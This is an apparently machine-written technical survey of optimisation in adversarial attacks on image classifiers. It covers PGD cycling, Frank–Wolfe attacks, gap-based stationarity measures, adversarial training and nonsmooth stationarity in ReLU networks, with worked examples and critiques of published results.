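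| Model | Images | Robust accuracy | Steps, full run | Steps, early stop | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 42% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.8 million | 0.2 million | 96% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 2% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 46% |

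The attack takes nearly all its steps on images where it fails. A successful attack typically finishes within three steps, while a failed one uses every step allowed unless it enters a cycle. The saving is smaller on the CIFAR-10 model in the table because one attack entered a cycle of length two only after 845 steps, and another entered a cycle of length four only after 934.

Once a perturbation repeats, continuing this run will find nothing new, but that does not show that the image is robust. If the perturbation recurs at the next step, the attack is at a fixed point, which is stationary under an ℓ∞ budget. No point in a longer cycle is stationary.

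The attacker can spend the saved steps on new random starts. In a test on the seven CIFAR models with 500 steps per image, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Doldo and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's method with momentum and an adaptive step size, which they credit with avoiding cycles. Auto-PGD was weaker than the early-stopping version on five of the seven models, by about 11 percentage points on three of them, and stronger on the other two. Doldo and colleagues did not tune Auto-PGD and divided its 500 steps among five random starts, so the test does not establish that a constant step size is better.

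### The limit of very small steps

As α shrinks to zero, the path of plain PGD approaches a continuous curve. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes such a motion with a differential equation. Inside the budget, δ moves with velocity g. On the boundary, the equation removes the part of g perpendicular to the surface, so δ slides along the surface. The loss never falls along the path. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel moves at rate gᵢ until it reaches its limit and then stops.

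Haldar and Song acknowledge that the motion can stop at a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For L = δ₁² − δ₂², a start at (0, 0.5) leads to the origin, where any change to δ₁ would raise the loss. They propose modifying the equation so that the motion does not stop at saddle points. Even then, not all of its resting points would be second-order optimal, because some do not meet the first-order condition.

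The equation holds a pixel at its limit even when the gradient points back into the interval. For example, if L = −δ² with |δ| ≤ 1 and δ starts at 1, the gradient is −2 but the velocity is zero, so δ stays at 1, where the loss is lowest. Avoiding saddle points would not help, since this loss has none. The ℓ2 version has the same fault, because it removes the part of g perpendicular to the boundary whether that part points out of the ball or into it. Removing it only when it points outwards fixes this. PGD already does so, because a short step into the feasible set needs no projection.

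### Frank–Wolfe attacks

The Frank–Wolfe method stays inside C without projecting. At each step the attacker computes g at the current perturbation, finds the v in C with the largest inner product g·v, and moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

The new point is on the segment between two points of C, so it is in C by convexity. The linear problem has a closed solution for each of the usual norms:

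| Budget | Linear step v |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(g) |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε sign(gᵢ) in the entry i with the largest \|gᵢ\|, zero elsewhere |

These are the stationarity rules from the previous section, applied to the current gradient. As Chen and colleagues point out, a single ℓ∞ step from δ = 0 with γ = 1 is FGSM. The method also suits sparse attacks, because each ℓ1 step adds at most one nonzero entry to the perturbation. After ten steps from δ = 0, at most ten entries are nonzero.

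A common choice is γ = 2/(k + 2), with k counting from 0. For L = −δ² with |δ| ≤ 1 and a start at 0.05, the attack then moves to −1, 1/3, −1/3, 1/5, −1/5, 1/7 and so on. The first step badly overshoots the maximum at 0, and the linear step keeps jumping between −1 and 1, but the attack still approaches 0 because γ shrinks.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) shows that the final perturbation is a weighted average of all the linear steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is an average of sign vectors, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient entry kept the same sign throughout. After two steps with the usual step size γ, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and a pixel whose gradient sign flipped between the steps has changed by only ε/3. Old steps lose weight quickly, so if the sign flips only once, after the first step,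 the pixel is within 4% of its limit after ten steps.

The Euclidean length of the perturbation therefore depends on how often the signs changed, and it reaches its maximum, ε√n for n pixels, only if they never did. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step attacks on three network architectures. The lengths were well below the maximum for ordinarily trained networks but close to it for networks trained on adversarial examples, so the gradient signs had barely changed along the path in the second group. They prove that when the signs barely change, the early steps land near the final perturbation, so further steps add little.

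Chen and colleagues present smaller perturbations as an advantage of Frank–Wolfe attacks. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.05, their attack produced perturbations with an average ℓ∞ size of 0.019, against 0.049 for PGD, and succeeded after 4.8 steps on average instead of 8.7. This is useful to an attacker who wants any successful perturbation, preferably a small one. The small size also means that the attack stopped well before it solved the maximum-loss problem. Pixel limits aside, a perturbation that does not use the whole budget is stationary only where the gradient is zero.

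### How fast Frank–Wolfe approaches stationarity

The Frank–Wolfe gap G = g·(v − δ), which is zero exactly at stationary points, comes free with each linear step. Let D be the Euclidean diameter of C and K the smoothness constant from before. One step with weight γ changes δ by γ(v − δ), so

new loss ≥ old loss + γG − ½Kγ²D².

Adding up T steps, and using the fact that the loss cannot rise above its maximum L_max from its starting value L₀, gives

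smallest gap ≤ (L_max − L₀)/(γT) + ½KγD².

The constant γ that makes the right side smallest yields

smallest gap ≤ D√(2K(L_max − L₀)/T),

provided T is large enough for this γ to be at most 1. The bound is of order 1/√T, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps. It needs no concavity, but it covers only the best point along the path, and a small gap does not imply a high loss. The diameter is 2ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 2ε√n under ℓ∞, so for the same ε and K the ℓ∞ bound is √n times larger.

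Chen and colleagues prove a rate of the same order for a version with momentum, which chooses v from a running average of gradients,

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,

where m is now this average and not the margin. Their bound is larger than the one above by a factor of √((3 − β)/(1 − β)), or about 4.6 at β = 0.9, although they found that momentum sped up the attack in practice. They concede that smoothness does not hold for neural networks in general. They argue that batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations inside the network, brings many modern networks closer to it.

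Faster rates exist for strongly convex sets, whose boundaries curve everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as that of an ℓ2 ball does. In their survey, Bomze and colleagues list a rate of order 1/T² on such sets, and geometric convergence if the gradient also stays away from zero. An ℓ∞ ball is not strongly convex because its faces are flat.

When the constraint set has flat faces, a small change in the gradient can move the linear step a long way. If g changes from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01), the step on an ℓ∞ ball jumps from the corner (ε, ε) to (ε, −ε), a distance of 2ε. On an ℓ2 ball it moves by only about 0.02ε. Near a solution on a flat face, the method can therefore keep zigzagging between distant corners. The survey lists the faster rates only for strongly convex objectives, so for an ℓ2 attack to get them, the loss would have to be strongly concave in the perturbation.

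Two variants can reduce zigzagging by keeping track of the corners whose weighted average is δ. An away step moves δ directly away from the worst of these corners, and a pairwise step shifts weight from the worst corner to the new one. On sets with flat faces, both variants converge geometrically for strongly convex objectives, but this guarantee does not cover a neural network's loss.

### A comparison under an ℓ1 budget

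In December 2025, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared these methods with PGD. One test used ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The network classifies 94.37% of them correctly without an attack. With an ℓ1 budget of 64/255 and ten steps, the results were:

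| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average number of changed entries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.78 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Frank–Wolfe with away steps | 92.10% | 2.79 |

Frank–Wolfe also took about 13 milliseconds per image, against 1,305 for PGD. The variants brought no improvement over the basic method.

Both attacks reduced accuracy only slightly. The network lost 229 correct answers out of 10,000 under Frank–Wolfe and 18 under PGD. One reason is the small budget, which allows a total change of about 0.25. Croce and Hein used 12 for ℓ1 attacks, about 48 times as much. Spreading 0.25 evenly over 2,957 entries changes each by about a fiftieth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

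The spread itself suggests something is wrong with this PGD. A stationary ℓ1 perturbation puts the budget on the entries with the largest |gᵢ|. Exact projection moves a plain gradient step towards such a perturbation, because it shrinks every entry by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero. If α times the difference between the two largest |gᵢ| is at least ε, a single plain step from zero, projected exactly, gives the same perturbation as the first Frank–Wolfe step. Two simple choices would produce a dense perturbation. A plain step that is too short does not reach the boundary, so the projection removes nothing. A sign step from zero divides the budget equally, so its gain is proportional to the average |gᵢ| instead of the largest. With the three-pixel gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, this halves the gain from 0.3 to 0.15.

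Results for logistic regression on MNIST also support this. The model's scores are linear, so one good step should produce most of the attack's effect. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, one Frank–Wolfe step lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while three PGD steps lowered it only to 92.63%. At the smallest budget, accuracy under PGD was 92.69%, slightly higher than with no attack. The comparison therefore shows that Frank–Wolfe beats a poorly performing version of ℓ1 PGD. A stronger test would include the ℓ1 attack of Croce and Hein, which projects exactly onto the intersection of the budget and the pixel range. FGSM, the only other baseline, used an ℓ∞ budget, so its much larger effect on accuracy is not comparable.

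Korotkova and Katrutsa also report that Frank–Wolfe did best against a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but the figures for ten Frank–Wolfe steps are probably a copying error. They are identical to the ResNet-56 figures at all four budgets, including the average of 2.78 changed entries, and differ sharply from the neighbouring results. At a budget of 64/255, they put the transformer's accuracy at 92.08%, compared with 97.21% after five Frank–Wolfe steps and 97.22% after ten steps with momentum. Without these figures, the largest advantage of Frank–Wolfe over PGD on the transformer is 0.07 percentage points, or seven images.

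## How can one measure how close an attack is to meeting the condition?

An attack usually stops after a fixed number of steps, at a perturbation that is only approximately stationary. In unconstrained optimisation, the usual measure of the remaining error is the length of the gradient, ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇L(x + δ). This measure fails under a budget because the gradient is usually nonzero even at the worst perturbation. In the three-pixel example, g = (3, −1, 0.5) at every δ, so its length is about 3.20 at both the clean image and the worst case.

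### The Frank–Wolfe gap of an attack

A better measure is the largest first-order gain that the attacker could still make without leaving the feasible set:

G(δ) = max over v in C of g·(v − δ).

This is the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is zero exactly when δ is stationary and positive otherwise. Chen and colleagues used it in 2018 to measure the convergence of their Frank–Wolfe attack. In 2019, Wang and colleagues proposed it as a measure for attacks in general and named it the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Despite the name, FOSC is a number, and the condition is that it equals zero.

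For an ℓ∞ budget without pixel limits, the largest value of g·v is ε‖g‖₁, so

G(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g = Σᵢ (ε|gᵢ| − gᵢδᵢ).

No term in the sum is negative, because |δᵢ| is at most ε. Each term equals |gᵢ| times the distance between δᵢ and the end of its interval that the gradient favours. For g = (3, −1, 0.5), δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the terms are:

| Pixel | gᵢ | δᵢ | ε\|gᵢ\| | gᵢδᵢ | Contribution to the gap |
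|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Most of the gap comes from the second pixel, which is at the wrong end of its interval. Since the gradient is constant here, 0.25 is exactly the additional loss the attacker could still gain.

The gap takes little extra computation, because PGD already computes g at each perturbation to take the next step. Only the last perturbation requires an extra gradient. The gap also does not depend on the pixel units. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient entry shrinks by a factor of 255 and every distance grows by the same factor, which leaves G unchanged.

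Wang and colleagues' formula leaves out the pixel range. If the clean image is (0.95, 0.6, 0.5), the worst perturbation is (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), because the first pixel can rise by only 0.05 before reaching 1. The formula gives a gap of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, although the true gap is zero. To correct this, one measures each pixel's distance to the end of its allowed interval after the pixel range has shortened it.

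### What a zero gap proves

Wang and colleagues write that the gap reaches zero when either the gradient is zero at an interior point or δ = ε sign(g), which they describe as a local maximum on the boundary. *AdAUC* (2022), which trains classifiers on data where some classes are rare, repeats this interpretation.

A zero gap proves only that δ is stationary, and the earlier example L = δ₁ + δ₂² showed that a point with δ = ε sign(g) need not be a local maximum.

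The list is also incomplete. Let L = −(δ₁ − 2)² − (δ₂ − 0.05)², with each pixel limited to a change of 1. The maximum is at (1, 0.05), where g = (2, 0) and the gap is zero, but g is not zero and δ is not sign(g). The first pixel is at its limit, while the second is inside its interval and has a zero gradient entry.

### The experiments of 2019

Wang and colleagues tested the gap on an eight-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255. They used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images instead of clean ones. The attack was PGD with ten sign steps of ε/4. They then ran the same attack on the test images and sorted the results by gap into 20 consecutive groups, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with smaller gaps had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and both relations were roughly linear.

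The groups contain different images, so this correlation may partly reflect which images are easy to attack. The range could also exclude many images, since most attacks in the training runs described below seem to have ended with a gap above 0.1. More direct evidence comes from following 20 randomly chosen images individually. As the attack proceeded, the loss rose and the gap fell towards zero, but the loss levelled off at very different values for different images. Wang and colleagues see this as an argument for using the gap, since its target value is the same for every image. It also means that one can't infer how high the loss is from a small gap.

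They next compared networks trained with attacks of 20 steps, with step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. In the last epoch (pass through the training data), the attacks used to train these networks had gaps more concentrated near zero. The losses had almost the same distribution for every step size, so the gap distinguished the more robust networks better than the loss did.

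Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, with a step of ε/6, made little difference to the robustness or the gap. Twelve such steps can move a pixel by 2ε, the full width of its interval.

### A training schedule built on the gap

In a 120-epoch training run, the gap was much smaller at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. To test this, they used the one-step FGSM attack for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. The final network was more robust, and the share of attacks late in training with a gap below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

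They therefore designed a schedule in which the attacks become stronger over time. At epoch t the threshold is

c_t = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0),

and PGD stops working on an image once its gap is at or below c_t, or after ten steps. On CIFAR-10 they set c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs.

The table compares this schedule with standard adversarial training and with an older curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps. It shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The last column shows accuracy under a 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

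| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8 layers | Step curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8 layers | Gap schedule | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | Step curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
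| WideResNet | Gap schedule | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The gap schedule gave the highest accuracy under every attack in the table. On the WideResNet, a much larger network, its advantage over standard training was largest against the weakest attack, FGSM, at 7.4 percentage points. It was 2.9 points against PGD and only 0.5 against the Carlini–Wagner loss. On MNIST, the advantage was below one point for all attacks.

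### Later uses and a related measure

Two later methods adopt the schedule, along with the 2019 paper's link between a small gap and a strong attack. *AdAUC* uses the schedule to maximise the probability that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) uses it to adapt a network from a few examples by training a small set of added weights, and reports a significant gain in robustness.

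*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) instead treats a large final gap as a sign that the loss is rugged near the image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The paper supports this interpretation of the gap with a proof for a single pixel. If every gradient along the path points the same way and the steps add up to more than ε, the attack finishes at the end of the interval in that direction, where the gap is zero. A positive gap therefore implies that the gradient changed direction.

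The same argument works for any number of pixels under an ℓ∞ budget, if the attack starts at the clean image. The converse is false, because the attack in the previous section's two-pixel example reversed direction on one pixel and still reached a stationary corner.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that the 2019 paper does not report shorter training times. Their own method, which does aim to save time, adjusts the number of attack steps with a different measure. At the start of each epoch, they run two Frank–Wolfe steps on a few batches. The first step leads to the FGSM perturbation. If k of the n gradient signs differ between the clean image and that perturbation, then after the second step, with weight γ,

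‖δ‖₂/(ε√n) = √(1 − 4γ(1 − γ)k/n).

If the average of this ratio is above a threshold, the method halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch. Otherwise it adds two. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one version took 16.9 minutes and reached 45.09% accuracy against AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, compared with 49.8 minutes and 45.38% for training with ten-step PGD.

The ratio is closely related to the gap at the FGSM perturbation. Every pixel whose gradient sign has flipped is at the wrong end of its interval and therefore adds 2ε|gᵢ| to the gap. Unlike the ratio, which only counts flips, the gap weights each flip by the size of the gradient entry. If no sign flips, the ratio is 1 and the gap is zero.

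### The length of a projected step

Another way to measure stationarity uses the fact that a plain PGD step leaves a stationary point where it is. The projected gradient mapping divides the displacement by the step size α:

M(δ) = [P(δ + αg) − δ]/α.

If the step stays inside C, M is the gradient. At the boundary, the projection removes the part of the gradient that the constraints block. In the three-pixel example with δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and α = 0.01, the first pixel cannot move, so M = (0, −1, 0.5), with length 1.12. With α = 1, the length falls to 0.22 because the other two pixels reach their limits. The gap does not depend on a step size.

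The two measures nevertheless approach zero together. With D for the Euclidean diameter of C,

α‖M‖₂² ≤ G ≤ (D + α‖g‖₂)‖M‖₂.

The point δ⁺ = P(δ + αg) is feasible, so G is at least g·(δ⁺ − δ) = αg·M. The test for a projection gives g·M ≥ ‖M‖₂², which proves the left inequality. For the right inequality, the same test gives g·(v − δ⁺) ≤ M·(v − δ⁺) ≤ D‖M‖₂ for every v in C. The rest of g·(v − δ) is g·(δ⁺ − δ), which is at most α‖g‖₂‖M‖₂.

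The mapping also helps to show whether a projected step improves the attack. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies attacks on networks that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled images after deployment. After the network adapts to a batch containing the attacker's perturbed images, it misclassifies other users' images that carry a chosen trigger pattern. The attacker also wants to leave all other predictions unchanged, to avoid detection. Each step therefore follows a compromise direction d instead of the gradient a of the attack objective, and once projected, it can make the attack worse.

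Nguyen and Nguyen derive a condition that rules this out. If the gradient of the attack objective changes by at most K times the distance moved, the step improves the objective whenever

(1 − αK/2)‖M‖₂ > ‖d − a‖₂,

where M now uses d in place of g. In words, the part of the step that survives projection must outweigh the difference between the two directions.

They also measured how often steps fail by rejecting every projected step that did not improve the attack objective. Across five adaptation methods, they rejected 3.18% to 3.41% of the steps, or about 16 or 17 out of 500. Rejecting these steps lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.38 percentage points, so the failures did little harm.

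This rate measures progress rather than closeness to a stationary point. A short gradient step from the clean image usually improves the objective, even though the attack has barely started. Near a maximum, a step of fixed size often overshoots and fails to improve it. Each step also uses a newly drawn batch, so steps can each improve the objective on their own batch without improving the average.

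### Small gradients and the scale of the loss

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the gap by ten but leaves the worst perturbation the same. A gap threshold such as 0.1 is therefore not comparable across networks or losses. Dividing the gap by ε‖g‖₁ removes this dependence on scale, and gives 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 in the three-pixel example. But this ratio is undefined where the gradient is zero, and it need not approach zero near a maximum strictly inside the budget. For L = −δ² with one pixel, it approaches 1 as δ approaches the maximum at 0.

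A more serious problem is that the gap is small wherever the gradient is small, because it is at most 2ε‖g‖₁. For example, suppose a logistic regression model has a single pixel with |δ| ≤ 0.1, margin m = −20 + 300δ and cross-entropy loss L = log(1 + exp(m)). At the clean image the gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an attacker who stopped there would appear to have converged. Yet at δ = 0.1 the margin is +10, the label has changed and the loss is about 10.

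The gap bounds the remaining gain in loss only if the loss is concave in δ, and this loss is convex. If the attacker instead maximises the margin, which is linear, the gap at the clean image is 30, which equals the increase still available. In exact arithmetic, a sign step would solve the problem with either loss. But if the margin is far enough below zero, a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The gap is then also zero, and a sign step leaves δ unchanged.

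A defence can cause the same effect. Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack on a network that normalises its activations with the median of a batch instead of the mean. Changing an image that is not the median has no effect on the median, so the gradient through the median is zero for that image. If an attacker can influence other images only through these medians, a zero gap does not indicate how strong the perturbation is. Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this by computing the perturbations on the original network, which uses the mean. With one type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 77 to 84% of the targeted images despite the defence, compared with 90 to 96% without it.

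Small gradients could also explain part of what Wang and colleagues saw early in training. If a network's scores still vary little with the image at epoch 10, the gap is small even if the attack is poor. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the attacks were close to convergence. Comparing the gap with ε‖g‖₁ at each epoch would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Approximate maximisers in adversarial training

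For one image and a network with parameters θ, the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to lower is

Φ(θ) = max over δ in C of L(θ, x + δ).

To lower Φ, one needs to know how it changes with θ, given that the worst δ changes too. If the loss is smooth in θ, then by Danskin's theorem the rate at which Φ changes in a direction h is the largest value of ∇θL(θ, x + δ*)·h over all worst perturbations δ*. If there is only one, the gradient of Φ is the ordinary parameter gradient at that perturbation, so one can hold δ* fixed and take a normal training step.

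Mądry and colleagues use the theorem to justify adversarial training. They conclude that stepping against the parameter gradient at any worst perturbation lowers Φ, provided the gradient is nonzero. This conclusion can fail when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose two perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0), and their losses nearby are θ₁ and θ₂ − θ₁. A step of length s against the gradient of the first loss leads to (−s, 0), where the second loss is s, so Φ rises from 0 to s. A step to (−s, −2s) would lower both losses to −s.

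*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of the theorem for losses that are convex in θ. At a kink, Φ has subgradients instead of a gradient, and these are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst perturbations. In the example, they form the segment from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). The shortest vector on this segment is (0.2, 0.4), and the direction of steepest descent is its opposite, the direction of (−s, −2s). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite set of adversarial examples.

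Danskin's theorem also requires δ* to be a global maximiser, not just a stationary point. Liang and colleagues warn that a suboptimal perturbation can give a useless or even zero direction. For example, let L = θδ² with one pixel, |δ| ≤ 1 and θ > 0. The worst-case loss is θ, so training should reduce θ. At δ = 0 the gap is zero, but so is the parameter gradient δ², so training on this perturbation leaves θ unchanged.

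Mądry and colleagues note that if δ is the maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, the theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that set, so training still makes progress against this weaker attacker. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the problem inexactly, but reports that training still works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers. A perturbation with a small gap is not necessarily an approximate maximiser, because its loss may be far below the maximum.

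Wang and colleagues' convergence proof allows an approximate solution with a gap of at most τ, but it needs three further assumptions:

- The parameter gradient changes at a bounded rate as the parameters or the input change, and the input gradient changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change.
- The loss is strongly concave in the input over the whole ℓ∞ ball, with constant μ > 0.
- The random choice of training images gives the parameter gradient a bounded variance.

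Strong concavity does most of the work. Let δ̂ be the attack's result and δ* the worst perturbation. Strong concavity gives

μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖₂² ≤ ∇L(x + δ̂)·(δ* − δ̂) + ∇L(x + δ*)·(δ̂ − δ*).

The first term on the right is at most the gap at δ̂, which is at most τ. The second is at most zero because δ* is stationary. So δ̂ lies within √(τ/μ) of δ*. If the parameter gradient changes by at most B times the distance between inputs, the error in the training gradient is at most B√(τ/μ). After T training steps, the average squared gradient of the worst-case training loss is then at most 2B²τ/μ plus a term of order 1/√T. The 2B²τ/μ term does not shrink with more training.

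Under strong concavity, the only stationary perturbation is the worst case. The assumption therefore excludes the poor stationary points that make attacks on neural networks difficult, and Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as typically non-concave. They justify the assumption through a link to distributionally robust optimisation, where a penalty on the size of the perturbation can make a smooth objective strongly concave. However, their algorithm uses a fixed budget without a penalty.

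The algorithm does not guarantee the bound τ either. Its threshold starts at 0.5, and each attack stops after ten steps even if the gap is still above the threshold.

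## What changes when the loss has kinks, as in ReLU networks?

The derivations so far mostly assumed that the loss has a continuous gradient everywhere. Many image classifiers violate this assumption because they contain ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a), and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 0.

### Linear pieces

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a value a, and outputs max(0, a). The unit is active if a is positive and inactive if a is negative. For a fixed set of active units, every class score is a linear function of the perturbation δ plus a constant, because active units output a unchanged and inactive units output zero.

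The list of active units is called the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradient of a network output as a product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. This gradient is constant inside a region and can jump at the boundary, where some unit's pre-activation a is zero.

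A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, and so is the margin, which has further kinks where two wrong classes tie. The cross-entropy is a smooth function of the scores, so it can curve inside a region where the scores are linear, but it has kinks only at the boundaries between regions.

The one-pixel margin from the opening section, m(δ) = −0.15 + max(0, δ) + 2·max(0, −δ), has slope −2 left of zero and 1 right of it, so it has no derivative at the clean image, δ = 0. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so backpropagation returns a gradient of 0 there. The Frank–Wolfe gap computed from this gradient is also 0, and PGD started at the clean image never moves, although the margin is lower there than anywhere else.

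### The condition with directional derivatives

The directional derivative of f at x along p is

f′(x; p) = limit of [f(x + tp) − f(x)]/t as t falls to 0.

The limit uses only positive t, so it can exist at a kink. *An Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Algorithm for Training Leaky ReLU Neural Network* (2022) notes that it exists for every piecewise smooth function that is Lipschitz, meaning the function changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Both the margin and the cross-entropy meet these conditions on a bounded feasible set.

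If x* is a local minimum of f over a convex set C, then

f′(x*; y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

The proof for smooth f still works, because it used the gradient only to evaluate this limit. *On the Finite Number of Directional Stationary Values of Piecewise Programs* (Cui and Pang, 2018) calls a point that meets the condition directionally stationary. For an attacker, the condition is L′(δ; v − δ) ≤ 0 for every allowed perturbation v.

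For a piecewise linear f, the condition is also sufficient for a local minimum. Near x*, f(y) equals f(x*) + f′(x*; y − x*) exactly, so if no directional derivative is negative, no nearby point of C has a lower value. Ye (2026) proves this without constraints in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, and the same argument works over any convex C. So when an attacker maximises a piecewise linear margin, only local maxima pass the directional test, whereas with a smooth loss, a saddle point or even a minimum can pass the first-order test.

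Cui and Pang also prove that if linear inequalities define C, as they do under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, a piecewise linear function takes only finitely many values at its directionally stationary points. They had noticed that a regression algorithm started from hundreds of points kept finishing at a few values. They expect the number of stationary values to be exponential in general, so the result does not make listing them all practical.

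### The Clarke subdifferential

The condition can also be stated using the gradients near the kink. In *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization*, Li, So and Ma (2020) construct the Clarke subdifferential ∂f(x) by collecting every limit of gradients at differentiable points that approach x, then adding all weighted averages of these limits. The averages are necessary because the only limits for |x| at 0 are −1 and 1, and neither is zero even though |x| has its minimum there.

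A point x* of C is Clarke stationary if some vector s in ∂f(x*) satisfies

s·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

If f has a continuous gradient, ∂f(x*) contains only ∇f(x*), and this is the smooth condition again.

Without constraints, every local minimum is directionally stationary and every directionally stationary point is Clarke stationary, as Tian and So's *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) records. The second implication cannot be reversed. Take one pixel with |δ| ≤ 1 and test the point δ = 0 under two losses:

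| Loss L | Nearby gradients of L | Clarke test at 0 | Slope of L in both directions from 0 | Directional test at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|δ\| | −1 and 1 | passes | 1 | fails |
| −\|δ\| | 1 and −1 | passes | −1 | passes |

With L = |δ|, moving either way from δ = 0 raises the loss, yet δ = 0 passes the Clarke test because the average of the gradients on either side, −1 and 1, is zero. Replacing L with −L only reverses the signs of the gradients, so at an interior point of C the Clarke test cannot distinguish a maximum from a minimum.

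The two tests agree for functions called regular, which include all convex functions. *A geometric integration approach to nonsmooth, nonconvex optimisation* (2018) states that, for regular functions, an unconstrained point is Clarke stationary exactly when no directional derivative is negative. With L = −|δ|, the attacker's f is |δ|, which is convex. With L = |δ|, f is −|δ|, which is not regular at 0. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) reports that the training loss of a ReLU network is generally not regular as a function of its weights. An attacker's objective can also fail to be regular as a function of the input. The one-pixel margin m is convex, but the attacker minimises f = −m, which is not regular at 0. The Clarke subdifferential of f at 0 is the interval from −1 to 2, which contains zero, but moving in either direction from 0 lowers f.

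Even testing a given point can be hard. If k units have a = 0 there, up to 2ᵏ linear pieces can meet at the point. Tian and So proved that, in the worst case, the approximate Clarke test is NP-hard and the approximate directional test is coNP-hard. Ye gives algorithms that run in polynomial time for any fixed number of variables d, but the degree of the polynomial grows with d. For one standard way of writing the function, Ye shows that the degree must grow at least linearly with d, under an assumption about the hardness of finding cliques in graphs. These results concern unconstrained problems, and the network examples are training losses in weight space, so they do not directly settle how hard the test is for an attack.

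### A maximum with no small gradient nearby

The loss L = −|δ| has its maximum at 0, but its gradient is 1 to the left of 0 and −1 to the right. At δ = 0.001 the Frank–Wolfe gap is 1.001, because the linear approximation keeps rising until δ = −1. Neither the gradient nor the gap goes to zero as an attack approaches the maximum. Tong and colleagues likewise conclude that gradient size is not a reliable measure of local optimality in ReLU networks.

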